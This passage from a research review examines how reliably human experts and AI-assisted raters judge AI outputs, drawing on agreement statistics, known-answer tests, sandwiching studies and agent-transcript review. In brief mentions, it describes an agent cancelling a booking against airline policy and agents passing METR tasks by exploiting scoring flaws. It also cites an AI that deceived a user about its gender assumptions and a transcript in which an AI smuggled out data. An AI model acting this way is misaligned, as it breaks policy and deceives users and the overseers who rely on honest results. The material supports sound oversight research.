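Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the two had no significant correlation (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers, they did correlate. Although citations are a crude measure of merit, the pattern suggests that reviewers could recognise weak work but not rank strong work. If the same is true of AI outputs, evaluators will become unable to compare good models before they become unable to reject bad answers.

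Experts in other professions also disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) collects earlier figures from medicine. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases. Psychiatrists diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about published cancer research. At least two of the three chose the same answer on 92% of questions, which the paper counts as consensus, but Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was only 0.34.

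### How far experts agree about AI outputs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts from each occupation read a request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work from a model and from a human professional, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. Agreement between two experts counted as 1 if they preferred the same piece, 0 if they preferred opposite ones and 0.5 if only one of them called a tie. It averaged 70.8%. Some of the disagreement was probably taste, because the experts often considered style and formatting as well as correctness.

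Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. This would fit with better models being harder to judge, but chance agreement could explain part of the pattern. If graders prefer the human's work 90% of the time, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time. If the preference rate falls to 50% because the model's work is as good as the human's, they would agree only half the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues thought it less suitable for their three-level scores, so their figures don't separate the two effects.

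HealthBench, another OpenAI dataset from 2025, contains AI answers to health questions and criteria for grading them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians marked a criterion as met or not met. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the marks were "met", kappa is roughly 0.36. Physicians mostly agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed more about those in between. Some of this pattern is inevitable because the analysis measured quality using the same marks.

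The analysis also tested two explanations for the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When medicine had no settled answer, the figure was 13.4%, practically no increase. A developer might therefore reduce disagreement by supplying missing facts before concluding that a task is beyond its evaluators. Most of the disagreement would remain, though, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

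*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards, then rated 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales. Reliability, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder.

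Interviews showed that the psychiatrists were applying different standards. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of what an AI should do, because almost none reminded the user that the reply came from an AI. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 96% of the cases where the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. The developer could fix this by deciding whether to require the reminder, but not by adding more raters.

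Two other studies found moderate agreement. Physicians grading 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, had a kappa of 0.51. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judging the claims in scientific answers had a kappa of 0.48 with one another, while an AI judge had a kappa of 0.59 with the experts. According to the paper, the AI's higher kappa reflects agreement with a noisy panel and doesn't make it a better judge. The evaluation team had set minimum agreement levels in advance and reported that the experts fell short of them.

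### Comparing AI outputs with human work

Low agreement among experts doesn't by itself show that AI outputs are harder to judge than human work. Physicians grading AI answers had a kappa of only 0.36, but NeurIPS committees did no better on papers written by people. To find out whether AI outputs are harder to judge, a developer has to keep the task, the experts and the criteria the same and vary only whether a person or an AI did the work.

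The developer would collect human and AI work on the same assignments, remove signs of authorship and mix the two. Two experts would judge each item before discussing it. The gap is the disagreement rate on AI work minus the rate on human work. The developer would repeat this with each new model, including some human and AI items from earlier rounds to check whether the experts' standards had changed. None of the studies above did all of this. GDPval came close, but its experts always compared a model's work with a human's, so it has no separate disagreement rate for human work.

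The samples need to be fairly large. With 400 human and 400 AI items and disagreement near 25%, the margin of error on the gap between the two disagreement rates is about six percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts evaluating AI research reports agreed much more when the systems they compared were clearly good, middling and bad than when several were close in quality. A new model whose work is closer to the human standard can therefore widen the gap without being deceptive. Comparing its work with human work of similar quality helps, but someone has to establish that quality by a method other than the experts' verdicts.

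High agreement among experts, combined with an outside check such as a test or a proof, suggests that a task is crisp. If experts disagree equally about human and AI work, the task is fuzzy, and the developer may need to choose a standard before setting a limit. If they disagree more about AI work and the gap widens with each model, the task is likely to reach its limit early. High agreement with no outside check is the result most likely to mislead, because the task may be easy or the experts may all be making the same mistake.

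### When falling disagreement is a warning

Suppose that experts make their mistakes independently of one another. They will then disagree on a share $2ps(1-s) + 2(1-p)f(1-f)$ of outputs, where $p$ is the share of outputs that are good. Disagreement about bad outputs is highest when experts approve half of them, and it falls as the false approval rate moves towards either 0 or 1. With $p$ at 0.7 and $s$ at 0.9, the figures are:

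| False approval rate, $f$ | Disagreement | Outputs approved | $s-f$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 66% | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 78% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 90% | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If successive models moved down this table, disagreement would first rise by ten points. This rise is the useful warning, because some experts are still catching errors that others miss. Once the experts approved bad work as readily as good work, disagreement would return to 18%, and a developer who tracked only disagreement might conclude that the problem had gone away.

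The approval rate and kappa do change, but they don't settle the matter. On the same assumption,

$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)(s-f)^2}{a(1-a)}$$

where $a$ is the share of outputs that experts approve. Kappa falls when $s-f$ shrinks, and it can also fall when the model simply gets better. If $p$ rose to 0.95 while $f$ stayed at 0.1, disagreement would still be 18%, approval would rise to 86% and kappa would drop to 0.25. That looks much like the bottom half of the table, although the experts are as good as ever.

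Errors that experts share are worse, because kappa can be high despite them. Suppose that 30 of 100 outputs are bad, 20 of those are polished enough to persuade every expert, and experts judge the other 80 outputs correctly. The experts never disagree, so kappa is 1, but $f$ is 20/30, or 0.67. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to push AI research towards such errors, because it mainly removes the ones that reviewers notice.

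Disagreement can also fall for good reasons, such as clearer criteria or a model that no longer makes borderline mistakes. The developer should worry when disagreement falls and approval rises on a task with no outside check. Closer review of only the disputed outputs would miss errors that every expert overlooked, so the developer should also have specialists spend much longer on a random sample of outputs that everyone approved.

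## Testing evaluators on questions with known answers

Specialists who re-examine approved outputs find errors after the evaluators have missed them. A developer can learn about the problem earlier by giving evaluators outputs of known quality and counting how many good and bad ones they approve. This known-answer test directly measures the two approval rates, $s$ and $f$.

### Building and running the test

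The developer collects the model's outputs on one kind of task and gets a reference answer for each. For tasks with clear right answers, hidden program tests or a known numerical result can supply the reference answer. For other tasks, experts can determine it by spending far longer on each output than the evaluators will. The developer can also plant an error in a good output and so know exactly what is wrong with it.

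In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. For comparison, the team collected bugs that an earlier rater had noticed in ordinary ChatGPT answers. These were more realistic than the planted bugs because the model had made them itself, but on average they were less severe and easier to find, since a person had already caught every one.

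A test that uses only errors people have noticed will therefore underestimate $f$. Planted errors could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on who plants them. A developer should use both kinds, add natural errors that only an automatic check or a much longer review found, and report $f$ separately for each source.

The developer then mixes good and bad outputs, hides the reference answers, and gives evaluators the same time and tools they have in their normal work. Nobody should judge an output they altered. Because people miss more errors when errors are rare, bad outputs should be as rare in at least one batch as they are in the evaluators' normal work. The developer should count "can't judge" answers separately here too, because an evaluator who declines to judge a bad output hasn't approved it. Jain and colleagues scored these answers as wrong.

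Careless data processing can produce larger differences than the ones a developer is looking for. In one dataset used by Shi and colleagues, older ratings were mistakenly included in the group that worked without AI help, so that group had about seven ratings per question and the others about three. The team took each group's most common answer as its verdict, which tends to be more accurate with more ratings, so unaided people appeared to do better than they did. In another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided group's answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% from one of the assisted groups, whose screen restricted what they could type. This difference in discarded answers accounted for most of the assisted group's apparent advantage.

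Reference answers can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets with at least 90% accurate labels, but they still found a transcript labelled innocent in which the AI had smuggled out data. Such mistakes matter most when evaluators are good. Suppose evaluators have an $s$ of 0.90 and an $f$ of 0.05, but one in ten of the outputs labelled bad is actually good. The measured $f$ would be $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.90$, or 0.135, nearly three times the true rate.

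### How many outputs the test needs

The precision of $f$ depends on the number of bad outputs in the test, $n$. An approximate 95% interval is

$$f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

If evaluators approve 50 of 200 bad outputs, $f$ is 0.25 and the margin is about six percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 19% and 31%. At the same approval rate, a sample of 50 bad outputs would give a margin of about 12 points, and a sample of 800 would give about three. Adding good outputs makes $s$ more precise but not $f$. If only a fifth of a model's outputs are bad, finding 200 bad outputs that occurred naturally requires reference answers for about a thousand outputs.

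Comparing two models takes more bad outputs than measuring one. With 200 from each, the margin of error on the difference between their false approval rates is about 8.5 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss a rise from 0.25 to 0.30. If evaluators reject all $n$ bad outputs in a test, the 95% upper bound on $f$ is roughly $3/n$. When errors are dangerous and $f$ has to be close to zero, evaluators would therefore have to reject 300 dangerous outputs without a mistake before the developer could show, at that confidence level, that $f$ is below 1%.

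These figures assume 200 different outputs. If ten people each judge the same 20 outputs, the developer still gets 200 verdicts, but verdicts on the same output tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.3, the 200 verdicts carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from six points to 12. A small group of evaluators causes a similar problem, because one unusually good or bad member can change the result.

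### Testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer

Reference answers are hardest to get near the limit of human evaluation, because even the best experts are unsure there. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying the problem by testing non-experts on tasks that experts can still judge. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written, and experts check the results only at the end. The non-experts' situation is much like the one everyone would face with a model that outperformed all experts, except that experts can still find the mistakes.

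*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this test, run at Anthropic. Five people answered 100 exam questions on specialised subjects. Five others had five minutes per question to answer 100 questions about short stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers checked answers against existing answer keys instead of asking experts. Participants could chat with an AI assistant they knew was unreliable. With its help, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

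These results leave out one participant from each group. Working without the assistant, one person had scored 84% on the exam questions, while the other four scored 57%. In the reading group, one scored 89% and the rest 49%. Both were excluded because they had outscored the model, and the design requires non-experts who score below it. That was reasonable for studying the method, but a developer measuring its own evaluators should include such people, and perhaps hire more of them.

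The reading task shows that an "expert" can be someone who just has more time. This suits AI development because a developer can compare ten-minute reviews with day-long reviews by the same kind of specialist.

GPQA, a set of 448 science questions from 2023, measured the gap between experts and other people. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that a web search would not answer them. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they had full access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored 25%. Experts in the field scored 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes.

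A popular subset, GPQA Diamond, contains only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes it useful for testing whether a new method helps non-experts, but it also guarantees that unaided non-experts do badly. Their score is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would misjudge a model's everyday answers. Picking from several options also differs from deciding whether to approve one finished answer, so GPQA scores measure neither $s$ nor $f$.

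Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and have an AI build it. These users know what they want but can't fully specify it or check whether they got it. Having experts judge a complete software system is expensive, and ordinary coding errors make it hard to tell whether the AI misunderstood the request.

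The design needs experts who are better than the model. Once a model outperforms them on a task, a developer has to rely on planted errors, answers that a program can check, or experts with much more time. The developer can also apply results from easier tasks to harder ones, but this assumes that the results still hold, which no test at the harder level has confirmed.

### Should a plan name a person or a person with AI help?

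The participants in Bowman's experiment did much better with an AI assistant, which suggests that a plan should name an assisted evaluator. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. This fits a less encouraging explanation for the results on the exam questions, in which participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the assistant said. That strategy can do better than either the person or the assistant alone without anyone spotting a flaw in an argument, but the gain shrinks as models learn what only people used to know.

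The largest test on safety-related tasks, published by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, supports this concern. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or whether a claim about a culture was true. Three people judged each item unaided, three judged it with one kind of AI help, and three judged it with another kind.

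In one version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from simply accepting the model's top answer. In the other version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often the most common answer among the three raters was correct.

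| Items | Unaided | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,957 | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Those Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |
| Detailed but unsafe robot plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With Sonnet's help, overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, so it made about 1,370 errors. Unaided raters got about 500 of those items right, while those with its help got about 280. On unsafe robot plans, $f$ rose from roughly 10% to 19% with candidate answers and to 15% with smaller questions.

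This did not show in the overall figure because Sonnet's help also made raters 7.3 points more accurate on items that the model got right. Weighting each change by its share of items gives $0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1$, a net loss of 0.8 points. If help had the same two effects with a model that was right 95% of the time, the same calculation would give a gain of about six points. Help from a more accurate model would therefore seem to improve evaluators more, even though they would still catch fewer of its remaining errors than they would without help.

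One conversation in the study shows how this happens. An AI answered a question about a user's health risk as if the user were male. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unaided raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's top suggestion was that the reply was truthful, with the correct reading listed as an alternative, and two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong answer. This mistake was common in the two datasets for which the team reported it. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset on deception and 16% of the time in one on emotional understanding.

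The study has important limits. The raters were crowd workers, not specialists. The team also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the 62.5% figure is a poor guide to how well people judge a typical output. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so different raters could explain part of the differences. The study also can't show whether the method or the model mattered more, because each kind of help used a different model. Any adviser that people listen to will lower their accuracy on the items it gets wrong, but here the loss was worryingly large while overall accuracy hardly changed.

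### Why people accept wrong advice

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, by Jain and colleagues, varied what the assistant displayed. Raters checked sentences written by Gemini that careful reviewers had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Across all 1,918 sentences, an AI checker was right on 87.7% and individual people were right on 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was low, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%.

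The team then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's work on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its searches and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. They scored 79.3% when the checker's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 84–86% when the checker was right but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

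Researchers can easily hide an assistant's verdict from evaluators, but not the output being judged, which is itself a claim by an AI. Recchia and colleagues tested how seeing such a claim affects people who then do their own research. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right.

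After this research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what a person already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in the answer may have taken that as support for the answer's conclusion. Paying participants $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

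Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, but it did not make them more accurate. Both groups were right about 74% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4. Ten people who did the same research with no AI help averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer does harm, but a developer has to measure how extra review time affects $f$, because longer reviews may not always reduce it.

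In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether experience with an unreliable assistant makes people more careful. In the first two, students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

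When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, 95% of those with the reliable assistant adopted its final answer, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable one. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, even though the unreliable assistant had already given four wrong answers in a row.

Those final questions were ones the students had been unsure about. In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. When the assistant had always been wrong before, 21% of students who had received feedback gave in to it, compared with 48% of those who hadn't. These were short discussions with an AI that had been told to persuade the students, so the percentages don't carry over to professional evaluators. But evaluators at the limit of their competence are in a similar position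 to the students without feedback, since they rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

A developer can supply some of the missing feedback by mixing items with known answers into normal work and telling evaluators afterwards which ones they misjudged, but it would then need new items for the next test. Practice can also change which kind of help works. When Jain and colleagues later returned to their pool of raters, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them quotations no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the checker's quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate.

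### Where AI help improves judgment

AI help has worked best when it points to something that a person can check. The clearest early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained to quote parts of a program and explain what was wrong with them. In 2024, OpenAI planted bugs in programs, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The team thought this was mainly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some bugs were hard to find.

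CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments and could edit or delete them wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The reviewers therefore helped mostly by removing false alarms, which protects $s$, while the AI accounted for most of the reduction in $f$. The experiment can't show how large either effect was, because every program in both test sets had known bugs and nobody approved or rejected the programs.

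A critic's false complaints are also easier to catch than an assistant's wrong recommendations. If a critic invents a bug, a reviewer can look at the quoted line and dismiss the complaint, but a wrong recommendation gives the reviewer nothing comparable to check. The quotations in Jain's study could be checked in the same way. A critic can still do harm by missing a flaw if reviewers assume that work it didn't criticize is sound.

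Showing people arguments for both sides may also help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with an OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when its own answer was wrong, though not overall. The team had not planned this comparison. When Jain and colleagues showed raters opposing AI arguments about the difficult sentences, accuracy did not improve, but the raters did not become over-reliant on the AI.

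AI help sometimes works simply because the AI knows more than the raters. In the study by Shi and colleagues, both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when laws or medical evidence justify treating groups differently. Unaided raters had done poorly on these questions, and the models had done much better. The improvement may come mostly from raters accepting the AI's answer, in which case the help offers little protection against the AI's mistakes.

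Another approach is to use people only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other sentences to people. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they could see the quotations. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human groups, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and people would never see the errors it makes with high confidence.

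### How AI help moves the limit

Suppose an assistant points out the flaw in a share $d$ of bad outputs. Evaluators approve a share $f_1$ of those and a share $f_0$ of the bad outputs whose flaws it misses. Their false approval rate with help is

$$f_{\text{help}} = d f_1 + (1-d) f_0$$

In an invented example, evaluators working alone approve 40% of bad outputs ($f = 0.40$). With an AI assistant, they approve 10% of bad outputs when it points out the flaw but 70% when it doesn't, because they assume that an output it hasn't criticized is good. If the assistant finds 80% of the flaws, $f$ falls to 0.22. If it finds 30%, $f$ rises to 0.52. If it finds 50%, $f$ stays at 0.40.

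With $s$ at 0.9 and a standard of $s-f \geq 0.5$, the unaided evaluators only just pass. With the better assistant, they could keep judging somewhat stronger models, but with the worse one they would already fail. An assistant that helps at first could later make them fail, because $d$ would probably fall as the models under review began to make subtler errors. Upgrading the assistant might raise $d$ again, unless the new assistant has the same blind spots as the model it is checking. Using a different company's model may not solve this, since in the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's and Gemini's results had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and unaided people.

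A plan should therefore name the evaluator that the developer will use, including the version of the assistant and what it displays. The known-answer test should include plenty of errors that the assistant misses. The developer can collect these much as OpenAI's contractors did, by first running the assistant on each planted error. Reporting $f$ separately for those errors would show whether people still catch anything by themselves. Having an unaided group judge the same outputs would show whether the assistant has raised or lowered the limit.

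## Judging long agentic work

AI help can point reviewers to a flaw, but somebody still has to look at the work. This is difficult with an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The record of its work may contain thousands of commands, edits and messages. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that such a record can be so long that reviewers want a model's help, even though people could understand everything in it. Length alone can therefore make human evaluation fail, even when reviewers have the necessary expertise.

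### What partial reading misses

Suppose a reviewer reads a random 10% of the steps in a record and catches 80% of the errors in those steps. If an error is isolated, meaning it shows in only one step, the chance of catching it is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. More skill would barely help, because a reviewer who caught every error in the steps they read would still catch only 10% of isolated errors.

The next table is for a reviewer who has time to read 100 steps. Each bad record contains one isolated error, and the reviewer rejects a record only after finding an error. There are no false alarms, so $s$ is 1 and $s-f$ equals the share of errors caught.

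| Steps in the record | Share read | Isolated errors caught | $f$ | $s-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 160 | 62.5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If $s-f$ must be at least 0.5, this reviewer reaches the limit at 160 steps, even though they judge each step as well as ever.

Errors that appear in many places are easier to catch. If an error appears in ten steps and the reviewer has an independent 8% chance of catching it at each one, the chance of catching it at least once is $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%. Reading a tenth of the record might therefore reveal that an agent keeps ignoring failed tests, but it would probably miss the one command that deleted a customer's files.

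Partial reading can show that one model makes far more errors than another, but it helps little in deciding whether any particular record is safe to approve. Suppose 200 of 1,000 records contain an isolated error. The reviewer would find about 16, and dividing by 0.08 gives an estimate of 200, with a margin of error of nearly 100. The estimate is precise enough for that comparison, but it depends on the 80% figure, which has to come from a known-answer test.

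Reviewers can catch more errors by choosing which steps to read. They could, for example, read every step that deletes data, spends money or sends a message. If they read 10% of the steps and notice 80% of the errors in them, they catch 8% of all errors when the steps are chosen at random, but 40% when the chosen steps contain half the errors. However, if the developer trains the agent on their verdicts, training will favour errors in the steps they skip, so they should also read some steps chosen at random.

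### Checking the result or checking the steps

A reviewer can also ignore the steps and check only the result, for example by running the finished program. The effort this takes doesn't grow with the number of steps. But it misses harm done along the way, results that are right by luck, and any quality the check doesn't cover. Reading the steps can reveal those problems, but it takes far longer, and a reviewer can miss a mistake when every step looks reasonable.

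*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares the two approaches on tau2-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy didn't allow it, but the agent cancelled the reservation anyway, and the conversation ended politely. A check of the final database failed the agent, because the correct outcome was no change. An AI judge that read the conversation and the agent's tool calls passed it.

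Across 2,160 conversations, the AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. It agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the database check failed. In a sample of 120, people confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a change that policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, or 10 when it was given the full text of long conversations. A judge built on a much stronger model still passed 6.

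A simple rule that uses no AI caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. This is a small sample, and the agents were GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, which are now old models. But such a rule takes almost no effort to apply to a record of any length. The developer has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, which is easy for cancellations and much harder for open-ended work.

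Conversely, checks of the result can miss policy violations along the way. Im cites another study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the agent's changes to data broke policy even though the final database was correct.

People found it hard to judge policy compliance too. Two annotators read the 120 conversations alongside the policy document. Their kappa was 0.69 for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. They agreed on whether it had followed policy in 65% of conversations. After meeting to align their criteria, they agreed in 74%, with a kappa of only 0.31. Labeling every conversation "compliant" matched the final human labels on compliance more often than any of the four automatic evaluators did.

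Im chose the sample partly to include cases on which the automatic evaluators disagreed, so people might agree more on ordinary conversations. Im was also one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same organisation. About half of the conversations were under 12,000 characters (a few pages), so length can't explain all the disagreement. Judging how an agent behaved can be a fuzzy task even when the agent's result is clearly right or wrong.

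### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks relies on checking results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the results:

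$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which an agent's chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest time horizon is about one human work week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far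 longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at a 40-hour week could therefore be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

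Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The larger problem for a statement about human evaluation is that the horizon measures how well a model does a task, not how long a person needs to check the work or how many errors they would miss. A program may verify a week of coding in seconds, while a lawyer might need a day to check an opinion that took two hours to write. METR's own scoring also needs some human judgment, because agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR flags suspicious runs among the roughly 1,000 in an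 evaluation, partly with AI models and keyword searches, and several people then review them. A cheating run that isn't flagged counts as a success.

The trend still matters for reviewers because doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. If the records that reviewers receive grew at that rate while review time stayed fixed, reviewers who read everything this year could read only about a tenth of the records next year. Naam's comparison suggests that records of real work will grow more slowly.

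### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

Software tests are among the best automatic checks available, and METR (2026) measured how much they miss. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a fix as correct if the code passes a set of tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects; maintainers decide which code a project accepts. They reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models. Nearly all the fixes had passed the tests, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written them.

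The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how subjective the decision can be. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a percentage of that rate, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted approval rates.

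Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, and others because they broke something else in the program or didn't solve the original problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since they had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The fixes were small (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), but someone still had to read the code to find faults that the tests missed.

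In an earlier comparison, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 harder tasks, whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. METR reports that agents' performance fell substantially there too when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. Large changes most need human reading, but reviewers are least likely to finish reading them.

### Judging work that people do worse themselves

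Maintainers could probably have written the fixes they reviewed. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, people did much worse than the best models but could still judge the work. The benchmark gives an AI agent a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with other AI models playing its colleagues. Its 100 tasks have 566 checks in total, each covering one thing the agent must or must not do.

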